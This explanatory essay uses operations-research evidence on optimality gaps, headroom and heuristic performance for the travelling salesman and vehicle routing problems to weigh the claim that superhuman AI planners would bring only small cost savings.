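# Diminishing returns to better optimization: evidence from operations research

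## What an optimality gap measures, and why it matters for AI

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics concerned with running operations cheaply and well, for example by deciding which van visits which address, which machine takes which job, and how many parcels go into each truck. For decades its researchers have measured how far simple planning rules fall short of the best possible plan, and on many standard problems the shortfall is a few per cent. Some people now treat these results as evidence about artificial intelligence. They argue that if a simple rule already gives a plan within 5% of the best possible one, even a very intelligent planner has little room to improve on it.

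The pessimistic argument is that simple rules already produce plans within a few per cent of the best possible on many routing, scheduling and logistics problems. No planner, human or machine, can beat the best possible plan, so an intelligence far above the human level would save no more than a few per cent on such tasks.

Whether better optimization brings diminishing returns matters to anyone forecasting what superhuman AI will do to costs and output. It is also a concrete case of a broader conjecture that intelligence brings diminishing returns, which the economics newsletter Noahpinion traces to the AI researcher François Chollet, among others. The whole argument depends on one percentage, the optimality gap, which is simple to define but easy to misread.

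### The terms

An *instance* is one fully specified case of a problem. In the *travelling salesman problem*, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, so an instance is a particular set of places with the distance between every pair. In the *capacitated vehicle routing problem*, vehicles with limited capacity deliver a given quantity to each customer from a depot, and the task is to minimize the total distance they travel. The *optimum* is the lowest cost achievable for an instance as stated. A *heuristic* is a procedure that finds a good solution quickly without guaranteeing that it is the best one.

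If a solution costs C and the optimum is OPT, its *optimality gap* is

g = (C − OPT) / OPT

A plan that costs 105 where the optimum is 100 has a gap of 5%.

For large instances, OPT may be unknown, so researchers compare with a *lower bound* or a *best known solution* instead. A lower bound is a computed cost that no solution can beat. A best known solution is the lowest-cost solution anyone has found, whether or not it has been proved optimal. In *Comparability*, a talk on how to test algorithms, Johnson calls the best known solution a "moving target". OPT lies between the lower bound and the cost of the best known solution, and may equal either.

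The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains how to compute a lower bound on the length of the best travelling salesman tour without knowing that tour. Each link between two places has the value 1 if the tour uses it and 0 if it does not. At each place, the values of the links must add up to two, for one arrival and one departure. For any group of places short of the whole set, the values of the links leading out of the group must add up to at least two, since otherwise the tour would break into separate loops. The method keeps these rules but allows fractional values, so that a link can be half used. This still allows every real tour, along with many impossible ones, so the shortest fractional solution cannot be longer than the best tour. A computer can find this solution far more easily than the best tour, and its length is the *Held-Karp bound*.

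On ordinary instances, this lower bound is only slightly below the optimum. In *Asymptotic experimental analysis for the Held-Karp traveling salesman bound*, Johnson, McGeoch and Rothberg (1996) found that the optimal tour is on average less than 0.8% longer than the bound on a wide variety of random instances. In later University of Waterloo data, covering a million random instances each of 100, 200 and 300 cities, the average gap was between 0.77% and 0.80%.

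### NP-hardness, and why exact answers still turn up

Both routing problems are *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for every instance of either one would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size. Most researchers believe that no such method exists for NP-hard problems, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If it holds, any algorithm that always finds the optimal tour must in the worst case take time that outgrows every polynomial, as Johnson and McGeoch (1997) point out in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*. The conjecture is still open, but Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that theorists had regarded since the late 1970s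 as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

NP-hardness is a fact about the worst case, and people regularly read more into it. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a newspaper's assertion that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That would be fair if the only method were to check every tour in turn. The Waterloo page announces a provably shortest tour of 81,998 stops, an instance with roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes possible tours. The team began with a fractional answer of the kind described above and kept adding rules that every real tour obeys and the current fractional answer breaks. Each rule pushes the lower bound up. Where that stalled, they split the remaining tours into two sets, for example those that use a certain link and those that do not, and carried on in each. Once the bound had risen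 to meet the best tour in hand, they knew that no shorter tour existed. (Shorter, that is, by the walking times that routing software had estimated. "Exactly as stated" is part of the definition of an optimum.)

Difficulty varies enormously between instances of the same size. Johnson reports that Concorde, the leading exact solver, took between 7.1 seconds and 38.3 hours to solve each of 10,000 random 1,000-city instances. Hougardy and Zhong (2018), in *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem*, deliberately built a hard instance with only 199 cities, which takes Concorde about 411,000 seconds, or nearly five days. Hoos and Stützle (2014), in *On the empirical scaling of run-time for finding optimal solutions*, found that some of the most widely studied types of instance tend to be much easier than earlier results suggested.

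So a dispatcher can learn little from the label "NP-hard" about whether a solver will finish today's instance, and even less about how close a heuristic will get to the optimum. Johnson and McGeoch cite a theorem that, if P ≠ NP, there is some percentage such that no fast heuristic can guarantee a solution that close to the optimum on every instance, even when direct routes are never longer than detours. But with the proof techniques of the time, no one could show that this percentage was as large as 1%.

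### From gap to headroom

The optimality gap takes the optimum as its yardstick. Whoever is paying for the present plan wants to know something slightly different, namely what share of the bill could disappear. Call the present plan the *baseline*, the plan or method against which anyone measures a saving. Its *headroom* is the share of present cost that a perfect optimizer could remove without changing the problem:

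h = (C − OPT) / C

Since C = (1 + g) × OPT, the numerator is g × OPT and the denominator is (1 + g) × OPT. The optimum cancels, leaving

h = g / (1 + g)

Gap and headroom are nearly equal when the gap is small, so a 5% gap gives 4.8% headroom. They diverge as the gap grows. A plan at twice the optimum has a gap of 100% but headroom of 50%, and headroom can never reach 100% however bad the plan. Johnson and McGeoch report an extreme case in which the distances between 1,000 cities were random numbers, not distances on a map. A respectable heuristic produced tours 980% above the lower bound, which is equivalent to headroom of about 91%.

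The heuristic is the *savings rule*, which Clarke and Wright published in 1964. It starts with a separate return trip from a hub to every other place. It then joins trips by linking pairs of places directly, starting with the link that saves the most distance and skipping any link that would rule out a proper tour. Wu (2026), in *Large-scale Transportation Optimization*, describes it as still the standard baseline for vehicle routing.

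On more sensible instances, with 1,000 cities scattered at random over a square, the rule does far better. Its tours average 11.3% above the Held-Karp bound. Set the bound at 100, so that the average tour is 111.3. Johnson and McGeoch advise adding about 0.7% to the bound to estimate the optimum, which puts it at 100.7. Then:

- the optimality gap is 111.3 / 100.7 − 1, or about 10.5%
- the headroom is (111.3 − 100.7) / 111.3, or about 9.5%

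On average, then, even a superhuman planner could shorten these tours by at most about 9.5%. Mistaking the bound for the optimum would give a figure of 10.2%.

Some software defines the gap differently from the definition given here. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, divides by the cost of the current solution, according to its help page *What is the MIPGap*. When the solver's bound equals the optimum, the gap Gurobi reports is therefore the headroom.

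### Three ways to misread a gap

A loose lower bound overstates the gap. On the 199-place instance that Hougardy and Zhong built, the optimal tour is 23% longer than the Held-Karp bound. The formula would convert that 23% gap into 19% headroom, even though the tour cannot be shortened. This is an extreme case for the travelling salesman problem, where the bound is usually very tight, but many problems have no bound nearly as good. Gurobi describes a more common case in which the solver finds the optimum early, while the reported gap is still 40%, and spends the rest of the run raising the bound to prove that the solution is optimal.

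Measuring against a reference value above the true optimum, such as a weak best known solution, understates the gap. For random cities in a square of unit area, the length of the optimal tour approaches a constant times the square root of the number of cities. Many researchers took the constant to be 0.765 and scored their heuristics against it, but Johnson, McGeoch and Rothberg estimated it at 0.7124. A tour that matched the 0.765 figure would have seemed optimal while being 7.4% too long. Johnson and McGeoch judge that many published claims of closeness to the optimum were too optimistic by 5% or more.

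Modern benchmark collections are much more reliable, though not uniformly so. In *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (2026), Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues report that exact solvers have proved the optimum for 61 of the 100 vehicle routing instances in the established X set. Nobody has improved the best known solutions to the others since June 2021, and the researchers expect any remaining error to be under 0.01%. For their new and larger XL set, they ran several leading heuristics at length to get starting solutions, then invited the public to beat them. In 30 days, teams submitted 1,932 improvements, and the reference cost of one instance fell by 0.42%. An error of that size hardly matters when a heuristic is 10% off, but it can matter a lot when comparing two heuristics that differ by 0.2%.

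However, a reference solution can be strong even without a proof that it is optimal. The University of Waterloo's *IDA8197*, the log of a single instance with 8,197 cities, records a tour of length 22,338 in February 2003. The proof that this tour was optimal came in April 2017, so the best known solution had been the optimum for fourteen years before anyone proved it.

Outside the research literature, the most common misreading is to treat a saving quoted without its baseline as a sign of how much room for improvement remains. On the smallest instance in the XL set, with 1,047 customers, the best plan at the end of the challenge has a total distance of 380,107. That is 1.5% shorter than the best plan from OR-Tools, Google's free optimization software (385,826), but only 0.03% shorter than the plan a specialized heuristic called AILS-II had already found (380,211). OR-Tools is not quite a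 fair baseline, because it ran with default settings on instances larger than its designers had in mind. When a company reports cutting its mileage by 15%, it is comparing the new plan with its old one, and usually nobody has measured how far the new plan is from the optimum.

### More computing, better algorithms, better designers

Even with the gap measured properly, "better optimization" can mean several things, and their returns diminish at different rates.

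The most familiar way to use more computing on a problem is to run the same algorithm for longer. The Korean tour shows how little this can improve a plan. According to the University of Waterloo, Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading heuristic for the problem, had a tour within 0.09% of the optimum an hour after receiving the data, and the optimal tour the next day. The whole computation, including the proof, took three months and some 44 years of processor time, and the proof did not shorten the walk. Faster machines can also leave the plan unchanged. Johnson timed one heuristic's code on a 10,000-city instance at about an hour on a 1984 computer and 0.57 seconds on a 2008 one, a speed-up of some 6,000 times.

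A better algorithm can cut the cost, the running time or both. On the XL instance above, AILS-II and OR-Tools ran on the same machine under the same two-hour limit per run, so the 1.5% difference between their best plans comes from the algorithm. The gains in running time have been much larger. Planners translate many routing and scheduling problems into a general mathematical form called *mixed-integer programming*. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that commercial solvers for it doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on fixed hardware, which compounds to more than 500,000-fold. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) tested programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, running 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. It concluded that progress in algorithms had mattered at least as much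 as progress in hardware.

There are also limits to how fast exact algorithms can become. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which about half of the problems already had exact algorithms whose running time grew as slowly as possible. The paper adds that approximate methods can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger than further work on exact ones.

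The evidence is thinnest for the argument about AI, which concerns a more intelligent *designer* of algorithms. On a fixed instance, headroom limits the cost saving no matter who or what wrote the algorithm. It doesn't limit how much sooner the answer arrives or how large an instance becomes practical, and it doesn't apply at all if the designer decides that the company has been solving the wrong problem. Experiments also rarely isolate the designer's contribution. During the 30 days of the XL challenge, teams could buy more computing time, rewrite their algorithms, and use AI to help rewrite them. The last 0.03% on that 1,047-customer instance could have come from any of these. Queiroga and colleagues single out using large language models to help discover algorithms as a promising direction.

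## The travelling salesman problem: what each better method adds

The travelling salesman problem is useful for measuring how much a better algorithm helps, because researchers have tried new ideas on it first for decades, many of them on the same instances.

The main methods are easiest to follow on a small map of six towns in two rows of three. Neighbours in the same row are 4 km apart, and the rows are 3 km apart. A, B and C run from left to right along the bottom, and D, E and F run from right to left along the top, so D is directly above C and F is directly above A. The shortest tour visits the towns in alphabetical order, returns to A, and is 22 km long.

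### Building a tour from nothing

*Nearest neighbour* always goes to the closest town not yet visited. Starting at A, it crosses to F (3 km), moves along to E (4 km), crosses back to B (3 km), moves along to C (4 km) and crosses to D (3 km). It must then return to A along the diagonal (8.5 km). The total is 25.5 km, a gap of 16%.

The *greedy edge* rule adds the shortest link anywhere on the map, then the next shortest, skipping any link that would give a town a third link or close a loop before it includes every town. Here it adds the three 3 km crossings and then two 4 km links, after which only a diagonal can complete the tour. The tour is again 25.5 km long.

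The Clarke-Wright savings rule does better on this map. With A as the hub, five separate return trips total 57.1 km. Linking C to D saves the most (13.5 km), followed by D to E, B to C and E to F. These four links reduce the total to 22 km. Linking the towns farthest from the hub saves the most distance, so the rule joins them early and has no long link left at the end.

Christofides's method, from 1976, takes more steps. It begins with the shortest network that connects all the towns, for example the three crossings plus the bottom row (17 km). B then has three links, while D, E and F have one each. A walk that uses every link once and finishes where it started requires an even number of links at every town. The method therefore pairs up the towns with an odd number of links, choosing the pairs that add the least distance. Here it joins B to D and E to F, which adds 9 km. The walk runs A,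 B, C, D, B, E, F, A. Since this visits B twice, the method skips one of the visits. Skipping the second, by going straight from D to E, gives the 22 km tour. Skipping the first saves nothing and leaves the tour at 26 km.

The choice of shortcut matters on large maps too. Johnson and McGeoch (2007), in *Experimental Analysis of Heuristics for the STSP*, found that careless shortcuts leave tours about 14.5% above the Held-Karp bound on random maps, while picking the best shortcut at each repeated town brings this down to 9.8%. (The S stands for symmetric, meaning that the distance is the same in both directions.)

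Christofides's method also guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the optimum, provided that direct routes are never longer than detours. Nearest neighbour has no such limit, and Johnson and McGeoch cite instances on which the ratio of its tour length to the optimum grows with the number of cities.

### Repairing a tour

The next methods use local search, which starts from a finished tour and makes small changes until no such change shortens it. *2-opt* removes two links and reconnects the pieces the other way. From the 25.5 km tour, it can replace E–B and the diagonal D–A with E–D and A–B, reaching 22 km in one move.

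*3-opt* exchanges up to three links at a time. The bad shortcut left a 26 km tour that runs A, C, D, B, E, F. A single 3-opt exchange moves B from between D and E to between A and C, which shortens the tour to 22 km. 2-opt would need at least two exchanges to reach the same tour.

The obvious continuation is 4-opt. But according to Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, in *Finding Tours in the TSP*, Shen Lin found in 1965 that 4-opt took far longer than 3-opt and gave tours that were not noticeably better. In 1973 Lin and Brian Kernighan published a method that does not fix the number of links in advance. On the 25.5 km tour, one of its searches could run like this:

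1. Keep A fixed and remove the diagonal D–A. This leaves a 17 km path from A to D.
2. Join the loose end D to a nearby town, E, and remove E–B. The path now ends at B and is 18 km long.
3. Note that closing the path from B to A would give a 22 km tour.
4. Carry on from B in the same way, then adopt the best tour found along the way.

The *Lin-Kernighan* method allows a step to make the tour temporarily longer, as long as the path plus the newly added link is shorter than the best tour so far. It never removes a link that it added earlier in the same search. In Johnson and McGeoch's tests on random maps, these searches averaged only about three steps, with each search starting from a 3-opt or 4-opt change.

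Lin-Kernighan also eventually reaches a tour it cannot improve. *Iterated Lin-Kernighan* then applies a "kick", cutting the tour into four pieces and rejoining them in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. It runs Lin-Kernighan again on the new tour and keeps the result if it is shorter than the old tour. Otherwise, it restores the old tour. Lin-Kernighan cannot normally find or directly undo this change, so the kick lets it reach tours it would otherwise miss. Each rerun is quick because the search starts only from the cities next to the cuts, of which there are at most eight.

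Keld Helsgaun's version of Lin-Kernighan exchanges five links in each basic step instead of two. To limit the running time, it considers only five candidate neighbours for each city. For each possible link, it computes how much longer a short network connecting all the cities would become if it had to include that link. It then keeps the five links that add the least, which may not lead to the nearest cities. DIMACS, a research centre for discrete mathematics, ran a public comparison of these programs, and its *Results Page* (2002) lists this ranking and the five-link step as the version's main new ideas.

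### Proving that no shorter tour exists

The exact method used for the Korean tour is called *branch-and-cut*, and the six towns are few enough to work through it by hand. At every town the two shortest links are 3 km and 4 km long. A tour uses two links at each town, and each link joins two towns, so no tour can be shorter than 6 × 7 / 2 = 21 km. The current tour is 22 km, so it is at most 1 km longer than the shortest possible tour.

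Splitting the tours into those that use the middle crossing B–E and those that do not shows that none is shorter than 22 km. Without B–E, the two shortest links at B and at E are both 4 km, and the lower bound rises to (4 × 7 + 2 × 8) / 2 = 22 km. With B–E, the two middle towns have only one other link each, so the tour must go directly from the left-hand pair of towns to the right-hand pair at least once. That adds at least 8 km and brings the total to at least 25 km. Concorde applies the same logic with fractional links and a very large number of extra rules.

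### The measured gaps

The figures below are for random points in a square. The ranges come from Johnson and McGeoch's 1997 chapter, except the one for Helsgaun's version, which comes from their later report on the DIMACS comparison. The chapter's instances start at 100 cities and go up to 1,000,000 for the quicker methods. The DIMACS report also supplies the figures for 10,000 cities, which are averages over three instances. It covers programs from 15 research groups and converts their running times to those of a single 500 MHz computer, though the converted times can be wrong by a factor of two.

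| Method | Above Held-Karp bound, all sizes | Above bound, 10,000 cities | Above optimum (estimate) | Gain on row above, in points | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 23.3–26.2% | 24.8% | 24.0% | – | 0.28 |
| Greedy edge | 14.2–19.5% | 16.4% | 15.7% | 8.3 | 0.20 |
| Savings | 9.2–12.2% | 12.0% | 11.3% | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| Christofides, best shortcuts | 9.5–9.9% | 9.8% | 9.1% | 2.2 | 1.04 |
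| 2-opt | 4.5–5.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% | 5.1 | 1.41 |
| 3-opt | 2.5–3.1% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 1.8 | 1.50 |
| Lin-Kernighan | 1.5–2.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.9 | 2.06 |
| Iterated Lin-Kernighan, one kick per ten cities | 1.1–1.3% | 1.24% | 0.59% | 0.8 | 22 |
| Iterated Lin-Kernighan, one kick per city | 0.8–0.9% | 0.89% | 0.24% | 0.3 | 169 |
| Helsgaun's version, one trial per ten cities | 0.7–0.8% | 0.69% | 0.04% | 0.2 | 1,840 |

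The estimates in the fourth column depend on how far the Held-Karp bound lies below the optimum. Nobody had solved these 10,000-city instances exactly, but the best tours in the study averaged 0.68% above the bound, so the optimum cannot average more than that. Johnson and McGeoch cite a conjecture that this gap is just under 0.65% for very large random instances, and the table uses 0.65%.

The correction makes little difference for nearest neighbour, but it accounts for nearly all of the apparent gap for Helsgaun's version. The study claims only that those tours are probably within 0.1% of optimal, so the 0.04% figure should not be treated as more precise than that. The correction can be larger on instances from real maps and circuit boards. Among those in the study with a known optimum, the optimal tour was up to 1.74% longer than the bound. In theory the optimum can be up to 50% longer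 than the bound if direct routes are never longer than detours, though nothing in the study came close.

The table has no row for exact solving because it had not succeeded at this size. Concorde averaged 39 minutes on the study's ten random 1,000-city instances, and its four listed times for 3,162 cities range from 1.7 to 6.2 days. Helsgaun's version, with one trial per city, averaged 18 seconds on the same 1,000-city instances and came within about 0.01% of the optimum. Concorde took about 130 times as long to close that gap and prove its solutions optimal.

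### What ten times the computing time buys

The gains get smaller further down the table, with one exception. The step from Christofides to 2-opt, where the methods change from building a tour to improving an existing one, brings a larger gain than either of the two steps before it.

Running times are too close together at the top of the table to compare, and they partly reflect how well each program was written. From the savings rule onwards the spread is wide enough. If a method with gap g₁ takes t₁ seconds and a better one with gap g₂ takes t₂ seconds, the gain per tenfold increase in time is

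(g₁ − g₂) / log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

At 10,000 cities this gives:

- from savings to Lin-Kernighan, about 10.7 percentage points
- from Lin-Kernighan to one kick per ten cities, about 0.7 points
- from there to one kick per city, about 0.4 points
- from there to Helsgaun's version, about 0.2 points

This is a very clear case of diminishing returns, but each of the last three steps still removed more than half of the remaining gap. The later methods save little distance because Lin-Kernighan left only 1.3% to save.

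The gains also depend on how a method uses computing time, not just on how much it uses. Suppose Lin-Kernighan has produced a tour of 10,000 cities that is 1.96% above the bound. Running it 1,000 times from different starting tours and keeping the best result would reach 1.71% in 7,250 seconds on the 1990s computer that Johnson and McGeoch used. Kicking a single tour 1,000 times reached 1.26% in 189 seconds, a better result in about 1/38 of the time.

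*Simulated annealing* randomly accepts some changes that lengthen the tour, and accepts fewer of them as it runs. On 1,000 cities, a straightforward version took over 7,500 times as long as 3-opt and found worse tours. Later refinements made annealing competitive with 3-opt and, given enough time, with Lin-Kernighan, but not with iterated Lin-Kernighan.

The gains from different methods also do not simply add up, because a better starting tour can lead to a worse final one. On 1,000-city random maps, savings tours average 11.4% above the bound and greedy tours 17.6%. Yet 2-opt reduces the excess to 4.9% when it starts from greedy tours and only to 8.5% when it starts from savings tours, which is worse than the 7.9% it reaches from random tours. Johnson and McGeoch suggest that local search needs some defects to work on, and that a good starting tour can have too few.

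Results for the same method vary more between implementations than the table might suggest. Three research groups submitted programs for 2-opt. On 100,000 random cities, the one packaged with Concorde produced tours 14.4% above the bound, compared with 4.8% for Johnson and McGeoch's. Concorde's developers built theirs for speed, and it considers only about half as many moves. Whether a new method beats 2-opt can therefore depend on which implementation it is compared with.

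### How far the figures carry over

Size makes little difference to the gaps on random maps. Lin-Kernighan is about 2% above the bound at 1,000 cities and still about 2% above it at 1,000,000, where it took a little over five minutes on the comparison machine. Structure matters more. On 15 large instances drawn mostly from geography and circuit boards, Johnson and McGeoch found averages of 6.9% for 2-opt, 4.6% for 3-opt and 2.8% for Lin-Kernighan, all somewhat worse than on random points. When the DIMACS organisers placed 100,000 cities in tight clusters, 3-opt left 6.9% and Lin-Kernighan 3.6%. The order of the methods stayed the same. (On tables of random distances, the simpler methods do far worse.)

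Johnson and McGeoch say that 3-opt's tours, about 3% above the bound, may already be good enough in practice. They admit that differences between methods as small as 0.1% are "unlikely to be of practical importance", and that the appeal of asking which method is best is largely intellectual. By that standard, the practically useful improvements in the table end at or near iterated Lin-Kernighan with one kick per city.

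The same authors warn against treating the travelling salesman problem as typical. Most problems of this kind seem significantly harder to solve exactly. Rules that build a solution piece by piece also perform poorly on many of them, while the best such rules for the travelling salesman problem get within 10 to 15% of the optimum in very little time. Because it may be one of the easiest cases, the small gaps in the table may not hold for planning in general.

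### People drawing tours by eye

The table compares only programs, but we also need a human baseline to assess arguments about superhuman planners. People are good at this problem when it is small and they can see it. MacGregor and Ormerod (1996), in *Human performance on the traveling salesman problem*, asked people to draw tours through 10 points in one experiment and 20 in another. The participants' tours clustered close to the best known solutions and were far better than those of three well-known heuristics. Difficulty depended on how many points lay inside the outer boundary, not on the total number of points. By that measure, the map of six towns is as easy as possible because it has no interior points.

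These are tiny instances, though. By 1995 an ordinary workstation could routinely find a provably optimal tour of 100 cities within a few minutes. The experiments suggest that a machine can improve little on the tour a careful person draws through 20 points, but they don't show how well people could do with 10,000.

### The largest instances

Exact solvers have moved far beyond the sizes in the table. The largest instance solved had 318 cities in 1980, 2,392 in 1987 and 7,397 in 1994. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tours* lists the next three landmarks as 15,112 cities in Germany (2001), 24,978 in Sweden (2004) and 85,900 locations on a computer chip (2006). The university's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes the chip instance as the largest solved to date. The Korean tour of 81,998 bars, finished in March 2025, is slightly smaller but the largest solved on a road map.

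Helsgaun obtained the optimal Korean tour by merging 47 tours from his program, and three independent runs soon produced tours of the same length. For 40,426 convenience stores in Japan, it took another eight weeks to prove that the tour already found was optimal.

A far larger instance, the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, is still unsolved. It covers 1,904,711 populated places and a few Antarctic research bases. The best known tour is about 7.5 million km long, and a lower bound on the optimal length shows that it is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum. The record tour of June 2003 was already within about 0.08% of the same bound, and 22 years of further work have shortened it by 0.036%. The latest improvement, by Yuichi Nagata in October 2025, saved 44 metres. The lower bound dates from 2007, so part of the remaining gap may exist because the bound is too low.

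## Vehicle routing: from the savings rule to the best solvers

The capacitated vehicle routing problem extends the travelling salesman problem to vehicles with limited capacity, so a delivery company must also decide which customers share a van. A valid plan is a set of routes that start and end at the depot, together visit each customer exactly once and never overload a vehicle. If a single vehicle can carry everything, the problem reduces to the travelling salesman problem, as Laporte points out in *What You Should Know about the Vehicle Routing Problem* (2007).

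Exact solvers can handle only much smaller instances of vehicle routing than of the travelling salesman problem. In *A guide to vehicle routing heuristics* (2002), Cordeau, Gendreau and colleagues wrote that exact methods could consistently solve instances with up to about 50 customers, and attributed this limit to the difficulty of computing good lower bounds. By 2009 the limit was about 100, according to Laporte's *Fifty Years of Vehicle Routing*. *Neural Networks for Local Search and Crossover in Vehicle Routing* (Santana, Lodi and Vidal, 2022) reports that exact methods can now solve most benchmark instances with 200 or 300 customers, though the time they need is still unpredictable. Most gaps for vehicle routing therefore compare a plan with the best known solution, not with a proven optimum.

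### The savings rule by hand

With limited capacity, the Clarke-Wright savings rule works as before, except that it skips any merger that would overload a van. Suppose four shops each need one pallet and a van holds two. The streets form a grid, so vans can only drive east–west or north–south. Measured from the depot:

- P is 6 km east
- Q is 5 km east and 3 km north
- R is 3 km east and 5 km north
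- S is 6 km north

Four separate return trips total 56 km. Serving shops i and j on one trip instead of two saves

s(i, j) = d(depot, i) + d(depot, j) − d(i, j)

For Q and R this is 8 + 8 − 4 = 12 km. The full list is:

| Pair | Saving |
|---|---|
| Q and R | 12 km |
| P and Q | 10 km |
| R and S | 10 km |
| P and R | 6 km |
| Q and S | 6 km |
| P and S | 0 km |

Combining Q and R gives the largest saving, so the rule puts them in one van. That van is now full, which rules out the next four pairs, and combining P with S would save nothing. This leaves three trips totalling 44 km.

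The best plan pairs P with Q and R with S, which saves 20 km and leaves 36 km. Either of the other ways to pair all four shops saves only 12 km. The savings rule therefore has a gap of 22% here, or headroom of 18%. Its first merger was a mistake, and as Cordeau and colleagues note, the rule cannot undo a merger.

The loss is usually smaller on standard benchmarks. Cordeau and colleagues report an average gap of 6.71% on 14 instances with 50 to 199 customers, with individual gaps from 0.2% to 11.9%. These results were measured after 3-opt had improved the order of stops within each route. That step would not have helped in the example because it cannot move a shop to another van. The whole procedure took 0.13 seconds on a workstation of the time.

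By 2009 the most accurate methods averaged within 0.05% of the best known solutions on the same 14 instances, according to Laporte's survey. Better methods could therefore close nearly all of the 6.71% gap, but many companies had probably not closed it. In 2002 most commercial routing software still used unsophisticated methods, some dating from the 1960s. Cordeau and colleagues explain that its developers put most of their effort into data management and user interfaces, and that routing experts often improved the software's plans by hand.

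### Moving customers between routes

Modern solvers rely on local search with moves between routes. They can move a customer to a different van, swap two customers, or cut two routes and exchange their ends. They also reverse stretches within a route, as 2-opt does. Trying every pair of customers would be slow, so most solvers consider only moves that place a customer next to one of its near neighbours.

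Santana and colleagues tested how many neighbours per customer local search should consider. For each of 100 benchmark instances with up to 1,000 customers, they applied local search to ten random plans and kept the best result. The average gap was 4.66% with 5 neighbours, 3.82% with 15 and 3.63% with 30. Going from 30 to 100 nearly doubled the running time and did not reduce the gap further. Even with 100 neighbours, the ten searches together took less than 0.4 seconds on average. Local search alone thus brings the gap down to about 4% almost instantly, and the rest of a modern solver is there to reduce it further.

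Local search alone is not enough because it gets stuck. In the four-shop example, no single move shortens the 44 km plan. For example, moving Q into P's van saves 10 km compared with separate trips but loses the 12 km saved by pairing Q with R, so the total rises to 46 km.

A solver can escape such a plan by removing several customers at once and then reinserting them. Removing Q and R leaves the vans serving P and S half empty. Adding Q to P's trip adds 6 km, and so does adding R to S's trip, which brings the total to the optimal 36 km. Solvers repeat this many times with different customers. Laporte describes an adaptive version that has several rules for removing and reinserting customers and more often uses the ones that have worked better so far. A solver called SISRs (slack induction by string removals) removes runs of consecutive customers. *AILS-II* (2022) introduced a solver of the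 same name for large instances. It keeps a single plan and alternates between disrupting it by removing and reinserting customers and improving it by local search.

Another way out is to let vans be overloaded for a while, with a penalty. Suppose the solver adds 5 km to a plan's distance for every pallet over the limit. Moving P into the van with Q and R reduces the distance to 34 km but overloads the van by one pallet, for a total of 39 km. That is less than 44, so local search accepts the move. Moving R into S's van then gives a valid plan of 36 km, which is shorter still. Solvers adjust the penalty as they run, because at 1 km per pallet the search would have stayed with the overloaded plan, and at 15 km it would have rejected that plan.

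### Breeding whole plans

*Hybrid genetic search* combines such penalties with a way of mixing two plans. Vidal (2020), in *Hybrid Genetic Search for the CVRP*, published a short open-source version called HGS-CVRP. (CVRP stands for capacitated vehicle routing problem.) It starts with random plans improved by local search, and then repeats these steps:

1. Choose two parent plans, favouring those that are short and unlike the others.
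2. Write each parent as one long list of customers, leaving out the returns to the depot. Copy a random stretch of the first list, then add the missing customers in the order in which they appear in the second.
3. Cut the new list into routes. A fast algorithm finds the best places to cut. Given the list P, Q, R, S, it would choose P–Q and R–S (36 km) over P, Q–R and S (44 km).
4. Improve the new plan by local search, with a penalty for overloading. If a van is still overloaded at the end, there is a 50% chance that the solver runs local search again with ten times the penalty.
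5. Add the plan to the population. Valid and overloaded plans have separate populations, and when either reaches 65 plans, the solver discards 40 of them. Duplicates go first, followed by plans that are long or too similar to the rest.

The algorithm penalizes plans that are similar to others because local search tends to make the population more uniform, and combining two nearly identical parents produces little that is new.

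Vidal also added a move that swaps two customers between routes and puts each wherever it fits best in its new route, not necessarily in the other's old place. Checking all such swaps directly would take time proportional to the cube of the number of customers. Vidal proved that each customer has only four positions worth checking, namely the place the other customer left and the three places that would add the least distance to the new route as it was before the swap. This makes the time proportional to the square of the number of customers. With the same time limit, the average gap on the benchmark described next fell from 0.21% for the 2012 version of the solver to 0.11%.

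### The X and XL benchmarks

Most researchers now test on the X set, whose 100 instances have between 100 and 1,000 customers and vary in geography, order sizes and route length. Researchers have proved the best known plans optimal for 61 instances and have found no better plan for any instance since June 2021, so the best known plans can hardly get any shorter.

Vidal ran eight solvers on this benchmark, all on one machine, with time limits from 4 to 40 minutes depending on the size of the instance. HGS-CVRP came first, followed by SISRs, which averaged 0.19% above the best known solutions, and FILO, another specialist solver, at 0.20%. LKH-3, which extends Helsgaun's travelling salesman program to vehicle routing, averaged 1.00%. Google OR-Tools averaged 4.01%, and on its worst instance the gap was 8.62%, compared with 0.55% for HGS-CVRP.

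The newer XL set has 100 instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers each. The average route has 3 to 187 stops, depending on the instance. Before opening the set to a public contest, Queiroga and colleagues ran eight solvers 60 times on every instance, for up to two hours per run. They also gave the same solvers 10 minutes per run on the X set and one minute per run on 10,000 instances that have 100 customers each and known optimal solutions. The table shows the mean gap in each case.

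| Solver | 100 customers | X set | XL set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-II | 0.009% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| FILO2 | 0.041% | 0.19% | 0.21% |
| FILO | 0.052% | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| SISRs* | 0.069% | 0.24% | 0.50% |
| KGLS-XXL | 0.158% | 0.48% | 1.00% |
| HGS-CVRP* | 0.003% | 0.15% | 1.36% |
| LKH-3* | 0.479% | 1.61% | 6.66% |
| Google OR-Tools* | 1.452% | 3.95% | 6.81% |

*Not originally designed for instances with up to 10,000 customers.

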